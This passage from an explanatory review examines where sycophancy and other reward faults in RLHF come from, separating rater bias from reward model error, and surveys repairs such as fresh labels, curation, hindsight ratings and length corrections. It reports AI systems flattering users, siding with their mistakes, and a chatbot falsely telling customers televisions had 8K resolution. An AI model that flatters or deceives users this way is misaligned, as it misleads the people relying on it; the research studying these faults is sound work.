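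OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

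Changing the weights on reward signals can cause sycophancy even if every signal is accurate. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 0.5 points and raises its score on user approval by 1 point. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total effect is −0.45 + 0.10 = −0.35, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is −0.30 + 0.40 = +0.10, so training encourages it. The developer's choice of weights causes this difference, since users' tastes are the same in both cases.

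Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the users' response. This resembles the pattern in which approval rises while an outside standard does not, and it points towards rater bias.

The case is still weak evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results from training with and without the thumbs ratings. The trial users also approved of the model as a whole, which included fresher data and other changes they may have liked.

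### Sycophancy without preference labels

Human feedback cannot have caused behavior that a model showed before it was trained on that feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning and inferred that earlier training had probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning, but the sycophancy remained.

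During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise texts that the user said they liked, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the poetry mistake less often. The effect of a reward therefore depends on which answers the policy already tends to write, and on which prompts it sees.

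Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through their whole training, using copies the developers had published after every stage. Each model first learned to predict text, then went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and then trained on preference labels. The table gives sycophancy scores on three tests. Each cell lists the score before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, after preference training and in the finished model.

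| | SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) | Tülu 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6% | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9% | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7% | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5% | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5% |
| Validates the user when giving advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5% | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8% | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0% |

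Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on examples had a much larger effect on validation. The biggest increase after fine-tuning came in OLMo 3's last stage, which followed preference training and used rewards for verifiable answers. That stage raised the model's score on opinions by 11.7 points.

The preference labels did lean towards agreement with the user. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes siding with the user from not doing so, and found it more strongly in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones for all three models. Training on the labels, however, added little to the models' existing tendency to agree.

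The study provides limited evidence about raters and reward models. Larger models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had themselves been through preference training, so the examples may already have reflected human raters' tastes. The preference stage used DPO or a related method, so the results do not show what a reward model would have learned from the same labels.

Developers can also introduce the fault through written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on scores from an AI judge. They tested 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, each with one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that favored its opposite. For social harmony, a language model wrote instructions to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, the rate of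 inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasized the value and 36.9% when they favored its opposite, and it was higher with emphasis for all 20 values.

The judge is the rater here, so this is rater bias, but it came from the instructions rather than from anyone's preferences. The effect is small compared with the 37.9% that the model reached with neutral instructions. The team had also picked values likely to produce the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

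Some sycophancy appears only when the model is in use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models 3,298 messages, none of which contained a valid claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. Since the models' parameters did not change, the profile triggered a tendency they already had, and the experiment cannot show which part of training produced it.

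### Weighing the explanations

Rater bias is the explanation for sycophancy with the most direct support, but only in some settings. People favor agreement when they rate advice about their own conduct, and Chatbot Arena's voters favor it even on invalid moral claims. Rater bias does poorly as a general account of human preferences, since Community Alignment's raters hardly favored agreement at all and people usually preferred a well-explained correction to a flattering falsehood.

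The reward model may plausibly over-generalize from its training labels, which would explain how mostly sensible labels could produce a sycophantic policy. This is the least tested of the explanations. Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing it by giving people and a reward model the same pairs of responses, but those people were not the raters who had trained the reward model.

There is a strong case that sycophancy in small open models has causes outside preference training. The case is much weaker for commercial models, because their developers rarely publish copies of the model from each training stage. Such causes also do not explain the GPT-4o update well, since the versions before and after it were built on the same pretrained model.

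Sycophancy may also have no single source, because the training stages multiply one another's effects. With the bonus of 0.58 from the earlier example and a tilt strength of 2, a policy that already endorses 20% of false claims will end up endorsing 44%, while one that starts at 1% will reach only 3%. A developer could therefore prevent most of the damage by fixing either the reward or the earlier training examples.

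## Choosing a repair for each source

A developer can repair a faulty reward by making the reward model follow its raters more closely, which corrects only reward model error, or by getting better judgments from the raters, which corrects only rater bias. The table shows both repairs applied to three of the earlier invented cases, in which the two answers are equally good and the longer one should get no bonus.

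| Case | Bonus for length before repair | Perfect fit to the same raters | Unbiased raters, same reward model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly added | +1.39 | +0.20 | +1.19 |
| Wholly learned | +1.39 | +1.39 | 0 |
| Cancelled | 0 | +0.85 | −0.85 |

A reward model that fits its raters' choices perfectly also learns their bias, because it is trained only to match those choices, whether or not they are right. When the model's error and the raters' bias offset each other (the "cancelled" case), fixing only one makes the reward worse. A developer therefore needs to know the direction of each as well as its size.

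### Reward model error: fresh labels on current answers

Reward model error tends to grow as the policy moves away from the answers that raters compared, so the most direct repair is to collect labels on what the policy writes now. Suppose the original labels cover answers of 100 to 200 tokens, and raters usually chose the longer one. The policy has since learned to write answers of 600 tokens. None of the labels cover a 600-token answer paired with a 300-token one, so the reward model extends the trend and predicts that raters will choose the longer answer 85% of the time. Raters who see such pairs choose it only 35% of the time. The reward model's error on these pairs is 1.73 − (−0.62) = 2.35 in log-odds.

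Another 100,000 labels on short answers might not reduce that error at all. About 200 votes on the long answers would be enough to estimate the raters' log-odds to within 0.3, and a few thousand labels spread across many long-answer pairs would give the reward model relevant training data.

Bai and colleagues retrained their assistants' reward model and policy about once a week on new labels. They also compared two policies trained on equal amounts of data, and crowdworkers preferred the one whose data included answers from later models. The benefit therefore came from which answers the raters saw, not just from how many. Labeling and retraining have to continue, because each new policy may write answers that the latest labels don't cover. An ensemble can help choose which answers to label next, though it will miss errors that all its members share.

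New labels do not reduce rater bias. They can strengthen it if the policy has learned to write wrong answers that raters accept, as the question-answering model did in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

### Reward model error: cleaner and larger preference sets

Many developers cannot afford new labels for every policy and instead try to improve the labels they have. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. The best 8-billion-parameter reward model they trained on those 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

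The team concentrated the early checking on the reward model's mistakes. Over eight rounds, people labeled a growing reference set, and the team tested the current reward model on it. For each reference pair, they then fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

number fetched = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.

Here p is the probability the reward model gave to the answer people chose. The method retrieved one similar pair for each pair the model predicted correctly with 90% confidence, and eight for each pair it got wrong. Language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples.

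In a test on an earlier version of the collection, 12 million extra unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set. Filtering a sample of new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points.

Liu and colleagues also varied what the human raters had to work with. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Training on labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. Giving raters notes on the task and the qualities a good answer should have raised it to 72.1, and a strict protocol with search engines, code execution and AI assistants raised it to 74.2. The three sets of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the gain from unaided raters is too small to attribute to their labels, but the gain from the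 full protocol is large enough.

That last gain probably came more from raters judging better than from the reward model fitting their ratings better, since a rater who looks up facts is less likely to reward a false claim. Careful curation can therefore fix both faults at once, and a benchmark score does not show how much of each it fixed.

Filtering with a reward model costs less but carries more risk. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels in four public preference sets. They used its scores, along with ratings of prompt quality, to select pairs from five sets. The resulting set was 30% smaller than the best single set, and policies trained on it did better on key benchmarks. But the labels that didn't match the reward model's scores were not necessarily wrong, because careful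 raters often split on such pairs. A filter that favors length will also discard many labels in which the shorter answer won, so it can strengthen a bias toward length in the remaining labels.

### Reward model error: separating content from spurious features

Other methods limit what the reward model can learn from the labels. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats each prompt and answer as generated by hidden variables, some of which depend on a known nuisance, such as length. The method first estimates the variables that are independent of the nuisance, then trains the reward model on those alone.

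Suppose two answers contain the same facts but one is padded. If padding affects only the length-related variables, the reward model can't distinguish the two answers and must give them the same score, whatever the raters chose. This repair removes a preference for length whether it came from the raters or from a poor fit. Ng and colleagues prove that the variables that don't depend on the nuisance can be recovered, in principle, if the nuisance takes at least two values and influences the other variables richly enough. They report that the method made reward models more robust on synthetic data and on text.

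The method's weakness is its independence condition. Detail takes words, so the amount of useful detail in ordinary answers also depends on length, and the method would class it as spurious.

When nobody can name the spurious factors in advance, Ng and colleagues propose using differences between raters. If one rater cares about accuracy, clarity and length, and another cares about accuracy, clarity and a cheerful tone, keeping only what they share leaves accuracy and clarity. The proof requires that every rater use all the legitimate factors and that no spurious factor be shared by all raters. If the second rater also cared about length, the method would keep it.

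Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, describe a correction that needs no retraining. They record a reward model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers. The average difference between the two groups, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then remove that direction before the model computes its score:

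corrected activity = activity − (activity · p) × p.

They tested this on math problems by having five reward models each pick the best of 64 answers. Among answers to the same problem, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Another way to reduce the influence of length on reward is to change the training data. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* reports that retraining on controlled pairs led to more concise answers.

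The correction did not work for sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which a reward model gave the right answer its top score when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Some of the original right answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result still suggests that missing knowledge does not fully explain why reward models reward agreement with mistaken users.

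### Rater bias: ratings after the outcome

The natural repair for rater bias is to inform raters better. One way is to give them search engines and code execution, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, but raters can't look up how a piece of advice will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcome and show it to raters before they choose.

The main test uses a shopping chatbot that is given the features of three products. The customer needs something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot about the features. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the chatbot when the conversation ends. In the hindsight version, the customer rates it after deciding whether to buy and learning whether the product meets the need. A 70-billion-parameter language model simulated the customers and supplied 10,000 preference labels for training.

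Liang and colleagues scored each decision 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest cost $400 scored 0.8. They recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained on each kind of label, across ten shopping scenarios.

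| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on products returned | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally well until they learned what they had bought. In one example, none of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the other said that none did. Reward model error cannot explain the difference because the team trained both chatbots with DPO, which doesn't use a reward model.

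The method works because a chatbot can influence what a customer expects but not what the product turns out to be. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as the chatbot's words cannot change it. The evidence comes from a setting where one fact determines whether the advice was good. The consequences of career or marriage advice take years to appear, and nobody has shown that a language model can simulate them well enough. Hindsight also doesn't fix a badly fitted reward model, which would fit the better labels as poorly as it fit the old ones.

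### Rater bias: auditing and relabeling

Sometimes the raters can no longer be reached and only their labels remain. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding out what such labels reward without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to express the difference between two answers through 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, and a second model checks the description against 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

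The features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so the audit misses some of the preferences reflected in the labels. It also leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, because its text representations are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. It is therefore unsuited to finding a preference for confident falsehoods.

On Chatbot Arena, refusal had the largest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answers often contained unsafe material. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing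 would give 25%). Other scores did not change significantly.

The reward model's original score of 8.9% seems to come from faithfully learning a preference that the benchmark's designers reject. At 46.2%, the model still fails most of the safety questions, but the gain is large for so few labels.

Relabeling would do harm if the original labels were sound. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves at the center or left in politics. In the examples Movva and colleagues examined, the topic appeared irrelevant to what users had asked. Reversing those labels would teach a reward model to favor digressions. The main risk in keeping them is that the model will learn to penalize the topic everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it. That would be reward model error, and the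 repair is to add labeled conversations in which sustainability is relevant.

### Principles, checks and AI judges

A developer can also replace raw preferences with something easier to inspect. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of preference labels into written principles that a person can check for biases. Movva and colleagues report that their own method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as this approach does, including the unsafe ones on Chatbot Arena that the principles missed. Written rules make a bias easier to see, but they can also introduce one, as the judge's instructions to value social harmony did.

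For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can often replace both the raters and the reward model, so this repair suits both reward model error and learned rater bias. Liu and colleagues point out that simple rules cannot capture many complex preferences. An incomplete check also has its own weaknesses, as did the rule that rewarded programs for passing two simple tests.

A language model is a cheap and consistent judge, but it is still a rater, and its consistency can make its biases worse. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu, Yi and colleagues (a different group from the Skywork team) cleaned HH-RLHF by asking GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better. They kept pairs where at least three verdicts agreed and set aside those that split two to two.

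Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, its verdicts vary independently, and a rule meant to remove uncertain labels keeps only pairs where at least three of four verdicts agree. The longer answer wins on 82% of pairs, the shorter one wins on 3%, and the other 15% are ties, which the rule drops. The longer answer then wins 97% of the remaining pairs. This raises the log-odds from 1.39 to 3.4 and removes most of the evidence that the answers were equally good.

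An AI judge therefore needs the same tests as a human rater, including a comparison with an outside standard.

### When a correction for length goes too far

Researchers have corrected for length more often than for any other feature, and the results show how a repair can go too far. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that people sometimes want the longer answer. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a hard subject may welcome detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants only a sentence.

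They compared four reward models trained on WebGPT. One was ordinary, and one learned from data balanced by length. A third, called Odin, learned separate scores for length and quality and discarded the length score. The fourth, their own, kept both:

reward = quality score + (weight for this prompt × length score).

A small extra layer reads the prompt and sets the weight.

| Reward model | Accuracy on raters' choices | Correlation between reward and length | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
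|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The two uniform corrections and the adaptive model all removed the correlation, but the uniform corrections lost three to four points of accuracy while the adaptive model gained one. The last two columns are weaker evidence than they look, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. With such a split, weakening a preference for length will almost inevitably trade one kind of error for the other.

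The team also trained policies and had GPT-4o compare them with the policy from the ordinary reward model. The adaptive policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while the balanced-data policy won 25% and lost 45%. GPT-4o may itself favor longer answers, but that can't explain why the adaptive policy beat the ordinary one, whose answers were longer.

Accuracy here means agreement with the raters. A fall in accuracy is a bad sign if the goal is to remove reward model error, but removing a bias that the raters really have will lower accuracy somewhat. Adaptive correction suits the goal of removing reward model error, since it tries to recover what raters want for each kind of prompt, and it would recover their biases just as well. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also refines the correction, by fitting the curve that relates length to reward instead of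 assuming a straight line.

Developers have already overcorrected some leading reward models for length bias. Fein and colleagues wrote math solutions in three versions: correct and concise (171 words on average), correct and wordy (477), and incorrect (184). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy. An older model preferred the correct solution much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, preferred it less often when it was wordy, so they could score a short incorrect solution above a long correct one.

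### How suppressing one bias strengthens another

Even a correction of exactly the right size can have side effects, because training will then push the policy toward whatever other features still earn reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* names this effect in its title.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that features follow a normal distribution and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training at tilt strength t then moves the average of a feature by

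t × sum over all features of (weight in the reward × covariance with that feature).

In this example, two features, length and confidence, each have a standard deviation of 1. Longer answers contain more hedging, so the correlation between the two is −0.5. The reward gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and t is 1.

| | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
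|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| After the correction | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.50 |

Confidence rose even though its weight never changed, because the correction removed the reward for length, which had been holding confidence down. A developer who examined only the weights would conclude that the correction had worked perfectly.

The paper tests this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained against a *Skywork-Reward-V2* reward model, with a penalty for every 100 tokens. Under the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but confidence predicted correctness less well (AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions but held steady on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, training left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged,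 so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious damage that measuring length would not reveal. It is less clear that the damage came through confidence. A rise of 0.04 seems small beside a 15-point loss in accuracy, and shorter answers may have left less room to work out the facts. Fein and colleagues also list this reward model among those that already penalize wordiness on math problems, so it may not have needed a length penalty.

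*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a clean repair from a harmful one, even if the score uses the true reward. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and changes only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the same correction can improve the answers cleanly, improve them while increasing another unwanted feature, make them worse by increasing such a feature, or make them worse without increasing one. Measuring the policies' own answers before and after the correction distinguishes these outcomes if the developer also measures the other unwanted features.

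*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how reward varies with length across a batch of scored answers, then subtracts the trend. In a later retest, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy gains reward by choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models ended up favoring shorter answers on one benchmark, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On math problems, best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model. The retest paper shares three authors with *One Bias After Another*, whose method it compares with this one, but it reports a failure of that method too.

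None of the 30 published repairs that the paper surveys came with the measurements needed to rule out substitution, in which a new bias replaces the old one. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another twelve improved the policy, but the published results included too little about other features to show whether substitution had occurred.

### Who decides that a preference is a bias

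Every repair for rater bias requires someone to judge that the raters are wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges that a developer who corrects for a feature has classified it as spurious, whether or not preference data could show that it is.

The case for deferring to raters is that they resemble the people who will read the answers, and developers mostly don't. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users rewarded flippant jokes, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers disliked them. It seems wrong to call either group mistaken about what it finds funny. Developers can also misread a preference, as a hasty developer might have done with sustainability. If they were free to overrule raters, they could class any inconvenient preference as a bias.

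The case for overriding raters is strongest when they would change their own ratings in hindsight. A customer who wanted 8K resolution and believed a false claim about it has no settled preference for being deceived, and the hindsight ratings show this without appealing to the developer's values. A fact check is a similarly strong reason to override a rating when the user wanted a true answer.

Harm to others is a harder case, because the voters who chose unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena may have known what they were choosing. But those answers could also affect other people, which is a good reason not to let the votes settle the matter. A developer who overrides the votes is enforcing a policy, not correcting a mistake, and should say so. Overriding them can also change rankings considerably. When Movva and colleagues reversed the unsafe preferences and recalculated Arena's rankings, 16 of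 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points.

Differences in taste should usually be represented in the reward model, rather than corrected or overridden by the majority. In Community Alignment, most raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A distributional reward model can represent that split, and a personalized one can score responses according to each rater's preference. Movva and colleagues learned each rater's preference on this one feature from up to 16 conversations, which improved predictions of that rater's other choices by about one point of AUROC. They did not personalize political features, so that the system would not learn to give people only the opinions they already held.

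### An order of work

The evidence supports a procedure that starts and ends with measurement.

1. Write down the outside standard for each kind of prompt, and who chose it, before looking at which labels it would overturn. List the features that should not earn reward by themselves, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
2. Collect pairs of answers from the current policy and add controlled pairs for the listed features. Have the original raters vote on them under their usual conditions, score them with the reward model and judge them by the outside standard. About 1,600 independent votes on a feature give a standard error of 0.05 in log-odds when opinion is nearly even.
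3. Calculate rater bias and reward model error for each feature, with their signs. If both point the same way, repair the larger first. If they point in opposite directions, prepare both repairs and apply them together, since removing one alone may increase the total.
4. For reward model error, begin with fresh labels on the answers where the reward model and its raters disagree. If the error stops shrinking, try better-curated data, another base model or a method that separates features.
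5. For rater bias, give raters the missing time, tools or outcomes. Relabel old data only where the outside standard is clear, and use a program to check answers where one can do the job.
6. Train a short trial policy on the repaired reward, or pick the best of many samples, from at least two different starting models. Measure both gaps again on the new answers, along with correctness and every feature on the list.

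The second measurement often changes the priorities. Suppose fresh labels cut the reward model error in the "mostly added" case from 1.19 to 0.10. The raters' gap of 0.20 is now the larger one, and it may have changed on the new policy's answers. If it has grown to 0.35, buying more labels from the same raters would waste money, and the next step is to change how they judge.
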